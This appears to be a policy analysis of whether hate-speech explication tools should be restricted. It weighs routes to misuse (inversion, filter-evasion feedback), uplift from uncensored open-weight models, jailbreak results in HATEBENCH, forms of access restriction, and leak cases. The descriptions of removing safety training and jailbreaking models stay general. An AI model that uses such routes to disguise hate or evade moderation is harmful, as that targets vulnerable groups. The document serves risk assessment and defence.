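AEGIS is a detoxifier. It marks the harmful words in openly offensive English, Chinese or Korean text and has a language model write a milder version. An explication tool starts with veiled text and makes it plain. Inverting a detoxifier would turn neutral text into toxic text, which is roughly what an explication tool does in normal use. The AEGIS warning is thus mostly about overt hate, the kind that filters catch best. Inverting an explication tool would instead turn plain hostility into veiled hostility.

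It is also unclear how much of AEGIS a bad actor would need. Park and colleagues trained the part that finds harmful words, but for the rewriting they used Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, two families of freely available language models, without further training. Someone who wanted nastier text could use those models directly.

Two other detoxification papers give similar warnings. *DiffuDetox* (2023) says its system could "hypothetically" turn non-toxic sentences into toxic ones, and calls for research into how well this would work. *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) openly released 16,000 pairs of toxic and detoxified sentences in German, French, Spanish and Russian, and acknowledges that people could use such data to build models that spread harmful content. The pairs cover only explicit toxicity, so a model trained on them in reverse would learn to add insults and obscenities,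 which takes little skill and doesn't help anyone hide hate speech.

For implicit hate, the more worrying risk seems to be running a detoxifier in its normal direction, which none of the three statements mentions. A detoxifier should remove the offensive style and keep the meaning, so if the meaning is hostile to a group, a perfect detoxifier would produce implicit hate. Actual systems are less consistent. AEGIS rewrote a Chinese sentence calling disabled people a burden to society as one calling them a part of society, which removes the hostility by changing the claim. In a Korean comment about left-wingers, it deleted the insult but kept the accusation that they don't know what they did wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rating of how well the English rewrites kept the original meaning was between 3.0 and 3.9 out of 5, depending on which language model did the rewriting.

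These warnings show that researchers find misuse plausible, but not how likely it is, because none of them cites a case or reports an attempt.

### Feedback

Someone with access to an explication tool can enter a veiled insult and see whether the tool detects it. The output also shows what meaning the tool inferred, which a classifier's label or score does not.

How useful this is depends on which tool the platform's moderators use. If they use the same one, wording that gets past the public copy will probably get past theirs too. If they use a different one, the public copy's results are a much poorer guide, because detection rates vary widely between systems. Of the most veiled posts in *SoftHateBench*, GPT-5 mini recognised 49.8% and LlamaGuard3-1B, a small safety model, recognised 0.6%.

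ElSherief and colleagues suggest using explication tools to show all users the implied meaning of a post before they publish it, so that they can see how serious it is and perhaps reconsider. They point to Instagram, which asks users whether they really want to post a comment that it has flagged as offensive, and they report that such warnings have deterred hurtful comments. This could well work for people who post in anger or don't realise how a remark sounds. But a user determined to post hate would see the same message and could use it to test their wording. Restricting the tool to moderators would prevent both uses.

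ToxiGen comes closest to measuring this route. Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3 write pairs of sentences for 125 prompts, one sentence with feedback from the classifier HateBERT and one without. HateBERT misjudged 26.4% of the sentences written with feedback and 16.8% of the others, counting both missed hate and false alarms. But the feedback also made the hate milder. For toxic prompts, human raters gave an average toxicity score of 2.97 out of 5 to sentences written with feedback and 3.75 to those written without it. So some sentences got past the classifier because they were less toxic, much as some human readers missed the hate in the most veiled posts in *SoftHateBench*.

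That experiment gave a program direct access to a classifier's scores. A person who reads an explication tool's answers and rewords a post by hand would learn more from each answer but work far more slowly.

Published tests of classifiers give more general feedback. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) matched 7,704 hateful and harmless examples to Facebook's 41 rules on hate speech and tested four detectors on them. On average, the detectors missed about a third of the hateful examples under the rules on the most severe hate and more than half under the rules on milder kinds. The researchers warn that someone could use the data to train a generator that targets particular rules and attack moderation "in a more structured manner". They consider this unlikely because the dataset is small. Its size limits what a model could learn from it, but a person could still learn the detectors'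 weaknesses by reading the results.

The same list helps defenders. When Zheng and colleagues added their examples to a detector's training data, the share of hateful examples it missed in an independent test fell from 44.2% to 18.5%, while false alarms rose slightly, from 20.5% to 22.9%. A platform can close a gap for every user at once by retraining its detector, but until it does, anyone who reads the published results can exploit that gap.

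### Which route matters most

Disguised hate is the greater concern because the third premise is most likely to be true of it. Forward use produces sentences that a person could write unaided and that even small models recognise, whereas disguise produces text that today's filters often miss and that a hurried moderator may pass as a harmless opinion. Disguise also seems to suit people who post hate. Indirect wording is easier to deny, and Zhao and colleagues assume in their detector's design that writers move from explicit to implicit wording to escape moderation.

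Forward use could also help someone harass a particular person. The harasser may not care whether the posts last, since several hundred open insults can do their damage in the hour before anyone removes them, and a tool that produces them automatically saves effort. But the short, formulaic sentences that explication tools write add little to what harassers can already do by copying and pasting.

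The dual-use argument's first premise is its weak point when applied to disguise. The evidence that machines can disguise hate comes from GPT-3, GPT-4 and the model behind *SoftHateBench*, none of which is an explication tool. Explication data might help someone train a cheaper or more reliable model for disguising hate, but these experiments didn't test that. Explication datasets also aren't the only source of suitable pairs, since a benchmark such as *SoftHateBench* contains explicit posts alongside veiled versions.

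Inversion and feedback also call for different precautions. Inversion requires the training pairs, and researchers have had copies of the Social Bias Inference Corpus and *Latent Hatred* for years. Limiting who can query a finished tool does nothing about those copies. Feedback requires answers from a working tool, preferably the platform's own, and the platform can decide who gets those answers. Feedback is therefore the best reason to keep a platform's own explication tool away from the public, even though there is less evidence for this kind of misuse than there is that general-purpose models can disguise hate.

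## How much a misuser would gain

The fourth premise of the dual-use argument was that people could not produce hate as easily without an explication tool. That is a claim about uplift, which is what a misuser gains from a tool beyond what free substitutes already give:

$$U = H_{\text{tool}} - H_{\text{substitute}}$$

Here $H_{\text{tool}}$ is the harm a person does with the tool, and $H_{\text{substitute}}$ is the harm the same person would have done with the best free alternative. Suppose someone uses an explication tool to write fifty insults about islanders and posts them all. If they could have typed the same insults by hand in the same evening, the uplift is zero, however harmful the posts are. If they could have typed only thirty, the uplift is the harm done by the other twenty.

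The idea of marginal risk comes from the debate about open-weight models, which are language models that anyone can download and run. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extent to which these models increase deliberate harm beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed ones. Nobody appears to have measured the marginal risk of explication tools.

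The best substitute for these tools depends on what the misuser wants. Someone who wants an open insult can write it themselves. A general-purpose language model, preferably one that doesn't refuse, can produce disguised hate in bulk. For feedback on wording, a misuser can look at which posts stay up on the platform.

### Models without safety training

Most developers train their language models to refuse requests for hateful text. Other people can remove that training from an open-weight model, and many publish the result on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Two research teams have counted these "uncensored" models.

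10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the more recent count. The company searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This yielded 17,727 repositories, each holding the files for a model or dataset. GPT-5 identified 12,360 of them, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, as related to removing safety training. Only 3,471 of those were original uncensored models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, 547 were blends of several models, and 178 were datasets.

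The number of distinct models is therefore closer to 3,500 than to 12,000. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often those decisions were wrong or how many repositories the search missed.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used family relationships between models instead. They collected 17,104 models and mapped the models and datasets that developers had used to build each one. They then labelled 1,218 models uncensored and 1,218 censored, and trained a neural network to infer the status of the rest from their descriptions and relatives. A model fine-tuned on a toxic dataset, for example, is probably uncensored. The network identified 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025. The researchers put harmful requests to 84 of them and confirmed that all were uncensored. Hugging Face had marked only 16.52% of the 11,598 as not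 suitable for all audiences.

That total includes models that never had safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose base model with nearly 20 million downloads. Hugging Face had less reason to flag those models, so the 16.52% may make its moderation look laxer than it is. The two counts also overlap because both teams searched the same site, so adding them together would count some models twice.

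Uncensored models don't always comply. In Lin and colleagues' tests, they answered 53% of requests about hate, insults and violence, compared with 19% for censored models. Uncensored models answered 89% of malware requests. These figures are rough because each category had only five requests and any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as an answer. But a misuser needs only one model that complies, so whether there are 3,500 models or 12,000 hardly affects how much they gain.

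Hardware is not much of an obstacle either, because writing an insult doesn't take a frontier model. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for many laptops. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups, but this matters more for sophisticated cyberattacks than for insults. Removing safety training has also become easier. A free program released in late 2025 reduced it to one command, and the number of new uncensored originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

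Hate speech doesn't seem to be the main reason people want uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use them on the code-sharing site GitHub. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document processing 16%, and 10a Labs names no category for hate speech. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, mostly concerning erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. But neither team could see what users typed, and a general chatbot without safeguards can still write hate speech for anyone who asks.

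### How much machine-written hate detectors catch

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, had six language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four small open-weight models) write about 34 identity groups. Half of the requests were negative and half were neutral or positive. Each model answered with its safeguards in place, and again after the researchers had used "jailbreak" prompts, which are instructions that get a model to ignore its rules. Annotators judged 3,641 of the 11,016 answers hateful and 4,197 not hateful, and set aside the other 3,178 as refusals. The hateful share of all answers rose from 9% with safeguards in place to 45% with them bypassed.

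The researchers then ran eight detectors on the 7,838 answers that were not refusals. The detectors caught between 76% and 90% of the hate. TweetHate, the best overall, had a macro-F1 of 0.864, and Perspective scored 0.821. The same two detectors scored 0.742 and 0.679 on posts that people had written on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The human posts came from a separate dataset, so the gap may have causes other than who wrote them. But there is no sign that hate is harder to detect when a machine wrote it.

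Shen and colleagues warn that detectors work less well on text from newer models, and cite a fall in Perspective's score from 0.878 on text by GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text by GPT-4. Judging by their other figures, false alarms probably caused nearly all of this fall. GPT-4 often swore in harmless answers, and Perspective correctly passed only 46.3% of them. With that many false alarms, Perspective would have scored only about 0.63 even if it had caught every hateful answer. Its score of 0.621 implies that it caught roughly 98% of them. The false alarms are a problem for people who swear harmlessly, but they don't help anyone spread hate.

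However, the requests were simple, and none of the six models is recent. The results apply to the fairly open hostility that a model writes when asked directly. Detectors did far worse on the deliberately veiled posts in *SoftHateBench*, which also came from a language model. A free substitute can therefore already supply both text that filters catch and text that they often miss.

Turning a veiled post into open abuse makes it easier to remove. In the Twitch audit, Shukla and colleagues put slurs into 110 posts that AutoMod had missed, and AutoMod then caught all of them.

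The experiment doesn't show whether AutoMod would catch an explication tool's output, because an implied statement is usually blunt but free of slurs. AutoMod may well miss "Islanders steal". About 90% of the hateful messages it missed in the wider audit contained no profanity, and it caught only 19% of the posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus that every annotator called offensive. But if AutoMod misses "Islanders steal" when a tool writes it, it would also miss it when a person types it by hand.

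Disguising hate speech helps a misuser less on platforms that seldom act against it. Tonneau and colleagues found that violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and that Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the users who posted hate.

### Whether machine-written hate has surged

Edman and colleagues argue that toxic text is already easy to make without HIPPO and that "there has been no evidence of a large-scale surge in synthetic hateful content." If they are right, hate online isn't limited by a shortage of hateful text, so one more source would make little difference.

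The first half of the argument is sound, and the thousands of uncensored models make it stronger. The second half is harder to check.

The broadest data on machine-written text in ordinary online discussion come from La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), who searched 51 Reddit communities for machine-written comments from 2022 to 2024 in *Machines in the Crowd?*. Such comments were rare overall but reached nearly 9% of the total in some communities in some months. Discussion forums had the least, and the share in the politics forum never exceeded 1.28%. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go to discussion forums to express their own views and have little reason to let a machine do it. The same may be true of many people who post hate.

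But the Reddit study did not look for hate, and its method would have missed most of it. The researchers kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, which excluded more than three quarters of the comments they collected, and hateful comments are often only a line or two long. They also counted a comment as machine-written only if their detector gave a probability of at least 99%. Short posts by language models are hard to detect. Tse and colleagues note that closed services can add a hidden watermark to their output, but someone running an open-weight model can leave it out. So the lack of evidence for a surge in hateful text is only a weak reason to think there hasn't been one.

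Bots have clearly flooded a site at least once. Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racism. Bots using the model made 15,000 posts in a day, around 10% of all posts on the site that day. This was a single operation on a site that tolerates hate, and it did not need an explication tool.

For images and video, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 contradicts Edman and colleagues more directly. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* examines 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026, which drew more than 30 million views, or nearly 100,000 each on average. CyberWell dates 98.4% of the posts to June 2025 or later and reports a sharp rise in volume at that point. Because its analysts chose the posts, the collection can't show what share of antisemitic content is AI-generated, and the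 timing of the rise may partly reflect when they started looking. These limitations cast less doubt on the number of views the posts received.

Of those posts, 79.2% were on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. An explication tool that writes one-sentence text summaries is little help in making a video, so we can't use most of these posts to judge how much the tool would help a misuser. The pattern of removals is more relevant. Platforms removed 63.5% of the posts overall, ranging from 88.2% on TikTok to 20% on X. The posts that stayed up typically relied on coded language, humour or stereotypes, or carried a disclaimer such as "#satire". This fits the evidence from text that disguise helps a misuser more than bluntness does, although platforms' different rules also affected which posts stayed up.

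*Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers an investigation by the Nexus Project, a group that studies antisemitism. The group reported that much of the antisemitic content on Instagram is AI-generated. On one newly created account, the first result for "synagogue" was an AI video of a rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, with over a million views. Harrison Dupré found similar videos when she searched on a decoy account. Meta disputed the report and said that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed consistent since 2025.

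Both accounts could be accurate. If AI videos have replaced cruder memes in people's feeds, the share of hate that is AI-generated can rise steeply while the total stays level. That share is a poor measure of how much misusers gain from AI, because some of them would have posted other hateful content without it. AI videos might still do more harm per view if they are more persuasive, and a count of violations would not capture that.

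Some of the makers may not be motivated by hatred. In the journal Digital Hate Review, Makhortykh and Kuznetsova describe a wave of AI-generated concentration-camp images in summer 2025 that people apparently made to earn money from platforms' payment schemes. People doing this want cheap, eye-catching images, which a text tool for moderators doesn't produce.

So Edman and colleagues' claim is out of date for AI-generated hate in general, but it may still hold for text. Even a surge in machine-written hate would not by itself be a reason to restrict explication tools, because if people were producing it with general-purpose models, they would already have good substitutes for those tools.

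### A ceiling on what restriction can prevent

Uplift limits how much any restriction can achieve. Let $d$ be the share of misuse that depends on the tool, meaning hate that misusers would not have produced, or not with the same effect, without it. Let $b$ be the share of that dependent misuse that the restriction blocks. The rest of the misuse, $1-d$, continues with substitutes whatever happens to the tool. The share of all misuse that the restriction prevents is therefore at most

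$$d \times b$$

If 5% of misuse depended on explication tools and a restriction blocked 90% of that share, the restriction would prevent at most 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, or 4.5%, of all misuse. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which shows the maximum for other values.

| Share of misuse that depends on the tool | Restriction blocks half of it | Restriction blocks 90% of it | Restriction blocks all of it |
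|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 40% | 20% | 36% | 40% |

When dependence is low, tightening the restriction prevents very little additional misuse. In the second row, going from 90% to perfect enforcement prevents another half a percent of misuse. Finding out whether the true dependence is 1% or 40% would be more useful, but no one has published an estimate.

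The product is an upper limit because some people who lose the tool will use a weaker substitute and still do part of the harm. The formula also leaves out the hate that moderators fail to remove because a restriction denied them the tool.

A small percentage can still be a large number of posts. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that about 225,000 hateful tweets were posted in a single day. If 5% of them (again an invented share) had depended on an explication tool, that would have been 11,250 tweets, and a restriction that blocked 90% of those would have prevented up to 10,125 that day. Explication tools probably contribute far less than that at present, because people can easily write hateful tweets without them.

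Dependence also differs by type of misuse. It must be close to zero for open insults, since a misuser can write them nearly as well without a tool. It could be high for feedback from a platform's own tool, because someone without that tool has to post a remark and wait to see whether it stays up. But there are faster substitutes. Shukla and colleagues recorded AutoMod's decisions on around 300,000 messages in channels they controlled, although repeated bans forced them to create 30 developer accounts. Restricting explication tools would not remove that source of feedback.

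### Where uplift could be larger

A misuser would gain more where the alternatives to these tools are poor, which is most likely in languages that general-purpose models handle badly. HIPPO, which Edman and colleagues trained only on English data, recognised hate least well in Arabic and Hindi and was notably poor with slurs outside English. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers performed particularly badly in non-European languages. Both findings concern detecting hate rather than writing it, but a model that recognises a language's insults and stereotypes poorly will probably also use them clumsily.

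An explication tool built by native speakers of such a language could then be the best available system for writing hate in it. Native speakers who want to post hate can do so without help, so the tool would mainly benefit outsiders, such as someone running a campaign from abroad. They would also face weaker moderation. Tonneau and colleagues' simulation suggests that about 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a comparable result. Weak moderation makes disguise less necessary, so in these languages the tool's ability to produce fluent, plausible text is a greater risk than its ability to help hate evade detection.

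New codes are another exception. A dog whistle is most useful while moderators don't recognise it. A general-purpose model trained before the phrase spread may not recognise it either, but a tool that specialists update every week would. The people who coined the phrase would learn from the tool that moderators now recognised it and that they needed a new one, and newcomers could use the tool to learn the vocabulary. Public glossaries give some of this information, but usually later. The gain would last only until the glossaries included the new codes or the in-group replaced them, and it comes more from the current list of codes than from the software that reads posts.

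Paired data could matter more if a model trained on inverted pairs disguised hate better than general-purpose models already do. Nobody has published a fair test of this, which would compare a model trained on the pairs with a current general-purpose model and count only the posts that escape detection and still make sense to readers.

A new English dataset would probably give a misuser little extra help, because it would have to improve on current models and on the roughly 20,000 human-written pairs that researchers already hold. A large, carefully checked set of pairs in a language that has none could give a misuser something that no free substitute offers, if it contained many codes that general-purpose models can't yet interpret.

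## The case for restricting access, and the forms restriction takes

Even though explication tools give little uplift, restricting them is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. The case for giving the tools only to trained moderators is that this would keep most of the benefit while preventing some of the misuse. Moderators need the output for their work, and they read it as a report about a post. They are also few enough to vet, and their employer can log what they do with the output.

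### Why moderators

A moderator has to decide whether a veiled post breaks a rule and may have to defend the decision on appeal. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, argue that a verdict of "hateful" is not enough for this. They want moderators to know what kind of attack a meme contains and why the system classified it as harmful. Their system, ExPO-HM, therefore writes an explanation before it gives a verdict.

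General-purpose services are not always dependable substitutes. Mei and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their comparison because the company's server blocked more than 30% of requests containing the memes.

It is less clear how much the explanations help. Crowd workers gave ExPO-HM's explanations a middling 2.2 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.6 for the same model trained with a more standard method. The workers knew internet memes well but were not moderators. If developers withhold the tool from everyone else, moderators' need for its output is a reason to let them keep it, but that need doesn't block any route to misuse.

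Restricting the tool to moderators addresses the risk of forward use, where the tool turns an implicit remark into an explicit one, because moderators read the output as a report. A moderator who sees "Islanders steal" beside the remark about the bikes takes it as a claim about what that remark means, and no islander sees it. A public website that printed the same sentence for anyone who asked would give people hate speech to post. A moderator could still copy the sentence and post it elsewhere, but moderators read openly hateful posts all day and could copy any of those instead.

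Logging mainly addresses the risk that people will use the tool's feedback to refine an insult. Someone doing this will enter many versions of it, and a log of each named account's queries makes that pattern easy to find.

Logging also makes it harder to invert an explication tool by using it to produce new training pairs, as GPT-3.5 did for ImpScore. Building a useful collection would take thousands of queries, which would show up in a log and which a daily limit would prevent. Neither measure affects the pairs that people already have. A log is also useless unless somebody reads it and can act on it. An employer can suspend a moderator, but the operator of an anonymous website can do little more than block an address.

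Vetting addresses all three routes because it screens people out before they can use the tool. A platform can check the identities of a few thousand employees, train them and have them sign an agreement, but it could not do this for everyone online. This works for paid staff but hardly for the volunteers Twitch streamers appoint. Vetting also relies on people's disclosures and records, so it will miss someone who hides their intentions.

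Supporters of restriction can add that wrongly restricting a tool is easier to correct than wrongly releasing it. A developer can open a restricted tool later, but can't recall copies of a model's weights (the learned numbers a computer needs to run it) after publishing them. Since nobody has measured how much explication tools would help people who want to misuse them, this seems to favour starting with narrow access.

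But the same reasoning would apply to almost any language model. Restricting a particular tool is justified only if there is a specific reason to think it offers more than its substitutes do, such as a weekly list of new codes, coverage of a language that general-purpose models handle badly, or use by a platform's own moderators. An English tool trained on *Latent Hatred* has none of these, so restricting it to moderators would prevent very little misuse.

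### Five forms of restriction

A developer can withhold the weights, the training data, the ability to enter any text, or the raw output, which for many tools is a bare restatement of the implied message. The five forms of restriction below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. A licence that forbids misuse. The developer publishes everything and tells users what they may not do with it. Nobody checks users before they download the files, and the developer would have to discover a violation and then pursue whoever committed it. All three routes stay open to anyone willing to ignore the terms. A licence mostly restrains companies and universities, which have a reputation to protect and can be sued.

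2. A gated release. The developer withholds the weights or the data until a user requests them or accepts terms. Sometimes a person reads each request, and sometimes a web form admits everyone who ticks a box. After the download, the developer no longer sees what happens. The user can generate insults, test wording or train a model in reverse on a private computer.

3. Access for vetted researchers. The developer or an outside body checks who the applicants are, what they plan to do and how they will protect the material. Everyone else gets nothing. Researchers who receive a complete copy could still misuse it in all three ways, so the protection depends on choosing trustworthy people and on their keeping the files safe.

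4. A logged interface that returns only reported claims. The developer keeps the weights and data on its own server. Users can type in any text, but the answer always takes the form "The post implies that...", and the operator checks their behaviour through the logs. This stops people from copying the model or its training data. Feedback stays open, because the answer still shows whether the tool understood the hint, and the operator may notice the testing only afterwards. Forward use becomes slightly less convenient, since the user has to delete four words.

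5. A tool that runs only inside a moderation queue. It explains posts that a classifier or a user has already flagged, and moderators can't type in text of their own. They therefore can't try out variations of a sentence, and the platform can link every output to a post and a member of staff. A moderator could still copy a sentence from the screen. An outsider could publish a veiled insult and see whether it disappears, but that is possible without any tool.

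The order is approximate because vetting limits who gets access, while an interface limits what they get. A dishonest researcher with a complete copy of the weights could do more harm than a stranger with twenty logged queries a day. A platform can also combine these limits by vetting its moderators and giving them the tool only inside the queue. Park and colleagues recommend that AEGIS run only behind an interface with a human moderator, which would fit either of the last two forms, depending on whether the moderator can enter text.

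The largest practical difference between forms of restriction is whether the developer gives users the tool's files or keeps them on its own server. A developer that keeps the files can cut off a user, lower the daily limit or change the wording of the output after discovering a problem. It can't do any of this with files that people have already downloaded.

### What hate speech researchers choose

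Researchers who build tools and datasets for hate speech mostly choose the weaker forms of restriction. One example is *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents ProKDA, another system that detects and explains hateful memes. A second is *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset for generating counterspeech (replies that rebut hateful messages). The dataset adds an implied statement to messages in English, Spanish and Italian.

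The table compares their terms with those of ExPO-HM, HIPPO and PEACE 2.0. "Planned" means that the researchers said they would apply the terms.

| Work | What the terms cover | Who may use it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, ExPO-HM | Trained models and related files (planned) | Researchers | Accept terms that limit use to detecting and preventing hate speech |
| Xu and colleagues, ProKDA | Trained model (planned) | Researchers | Accept nearly the same terms |
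| Damo and colleagues, counterspeech dataset | Code and data (planned) | Researchers | Research purposes only |
| Edman and colleagues, HIPPO | Code and models | Anyone | OpenRAIL-S licence, which requires responsible use |
| Damo and colleagues, PEACE 2.0 | Online tool and public programming interface | Anyone | None stated |

The terms for ExPO-HM and ProKDA prohibit any use that promotes or encourages hate speech. Neither team explains how it would check that an applicant is a researcher. Mei and colleagues link to their code and data on GitHub, so their access restriction seems to cover mainly the trained models.

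The two ethics statements cover the same five topics in the same order, often in nearly the same words. In both, the paragraph on misuse is about bias in the training data and doesn't describe anything a malicious user might do. Xu and colleagues compare ProKDA with ExPO-HM throughout their paper and may have followed its example. The statements show that gating is becoming customary in this small field, but they are poor evidence that either team identified a particular danger and chose gating to address it.

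Limiting the counterspeech dataset to research probably prevents little misuse, because someone who wanted to teach a model to disguise hate would get little from it. It has 496 hateful messages in each language, which is few for training a model, and most are openly hateful. Among those that contained a stereotype, annotators judged only 41 to be implicit in English, 73 in Italian and 167 in Spanish. The data could still matter for inversion, since two annotators checked every implied statement and corrected the bad ones, and pairs in Spanish and Italian are scarcer than pairs in English.

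Edman and colleagues released HIPPO openly, which fits their view that toxic text is already easy to produce. They also argue that communities should keep control of the moderation policies they live under. An open release supports this because a volunteer-run forum can download the model and apply its own rules without asking a university or a large platform for permission. The team chose 4 billion parameters for the main version partly to keep it affordable to run.

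PEACE 2.0 is intended for content moderators and researchers, but its programming interface is public, so anyone can enter a message and have the system explain it. It also rewords hateful messages while preserving their implied meaning, which is useful for producing training data. Together, these functions could make it easier for someone trying to hide an insult to get feedback on their wording. They would probably gain little, because the detector is a BERT model trained on a research dataset, not a platform's own system. Requiring users to register would still be a simple precaution.

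Three of the five works limit access to researchers, and none limits it to moderators. ExPO-HM's terms permit its use only for detecting and preventing hate speech but, read literally, would exclude a moderator who wanted to use it for that purpose. The reason is probably practical, since university teams don't moderate content themselves but do have colleagues who want to reproduce their results.

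The arguments for limiting output to moderators don't apply well to researchers. Researchers usually want the weights, and once they have them, nobody can log how they use them. They are also more likely than moderators to know how to train a model to do the reverse, turning explicit hate speech into implicit hate speech. And unless somebody checks applications, anyone can get access by claiming to be a researcher.

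### Vetted access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act sets out more serious vetting, though for researchers who want access to platforms' data rather than to explication tools. Before the law, researchers depended on whatever data the platforms volunteered, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator handles most applications because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

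The article applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the European Union, of which there are about 25. The European Commission (2025) distinguishes two kinds of access. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can already see on a platform, and researchers at non-profit organisations can qualify. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, and researchers who want it must meet extra conditions and apply to a regulator. The process under paragraph 4 has four main steps:

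1. The researchers apply through an online portal, which opened on 28 October 2025. They can go through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision.
2. The regulator checks the researchers and their project against the law's conditions.
3. If they pass, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform can ask for changes, which may lead to mediation, or challenge the request.
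4. The researchers get the data, and the regulator monitors whether they keep to the terms. A summary on the legal site Mondaq notes that they can lose access at any time.

The conditions are demanding. Bruns (2026) lists them in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, his notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Applicants must work at an academic institution, though not necessarily in the EU, and have no commercial interest in the results. They must be studying a systemic risk, such as the spread of illegal content, and need data that isn't publicly available. They also need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment and security that meets international standards. They must apply separately for each platform they want to study. Even successful applicants receive only the data that is necessary and proportionate for their research,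 according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. No researcher had obtained any data by then, a Commission official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Bruns noted that regulators had still approved none by Weller's talk in mid-September, nearly eleven months after the portal opened. They had rejected some applications and were still examining others.

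In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a research team describes its failed application for TikTok data. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened and received the Irish regulator's refusal on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. The application failed on five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, said enough about their independence from commercial interests, or shown that they could keep the data secure. Two members had previously taken part in a pilot on how to implement Article 40, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation.

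These reasons concern missing proof, and nothing in the team's account suggests that the regulator suspected bad intentions. Article 40 has so far shown that strict vetting can keep people out, but not yet that it can tell trustworthy applicants from dangerous ones, because there is no approved group to compare with those who were turned away.

The scheme could eventually cover the output of explication tools. Weller suggested that researchers might request platforms' internal records of how they categorise and flag problematic content. If a platform stored the implied statements its tool generated, a vetted researcher could perhaps request them along with the posts they explain. That would let outsiders check the tool for errors without opening it to the public. It would also create a new dataset of posts paired with their implied meanings, which is a good reason for the security requirements.

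Article 40 gives access only to researchers, so moderators can't use it. A platform could still copy its most useful features for its own staff by requiring a stated purpose and security checks, and by keeping the power to withdraw access. It would have to vet moderators when it hires them or assigns them to a queue, because a moderator who needs to understand a new dog whistle the same day can't wait 80 working days.

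## How access restrictions fail

A developer can choose a sensible restriction and still lose control of the tool. Someone with a copy may share it, careless vetting may let in the wrong people, or an authorised user may abuse their access.

### Copying

Explication tools are easy to copy. The main version of HIPPO fits on a cheap memory stick, and 20,000 sentence pairs take up a few megabytes, small enough to email. Once one recipient posts the files publicly, the developer can no longer tell who has them.

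In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the requests didn't affect copies on private computers. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

Withdrawing a model after publication works no better. According to The Gradient (2022), the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher also published GPT-4chan, his model behind the flood of bot posts on 4chan, on Hugging Face. Hugging Face first restricted access and soon afterwards disabled the model, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several of them offered copies elsewhere. In 2024 Microsoft deleted its language model WizardLM 2 a few hours after release because its researchers had forgotten a required toxicity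 test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, those few hours were enough for several people to download the model and upload it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

Announcing a restriction in advance can prompt users to copy what will be restricted. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, said it would ban models that imitate real people. Users had made sexual images with these models without the subjects' consent. Users organised to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. A host can delete such copies when someone complains, but *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a survey of model-sharing sites, lists a peer-to-peer system with no content policy.

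The number of people who hold the files matters a great deal. Suppose $n$ people have a copy and each has the same small probability $p$ of leaking it, through malice or carelessness. If they act independently, the probability of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The probabilities in the first column below are invented.

| Chance that one holder leaks | 10 holders | 40 holders | 500 holders | 3,000 holders |
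|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 39.4% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
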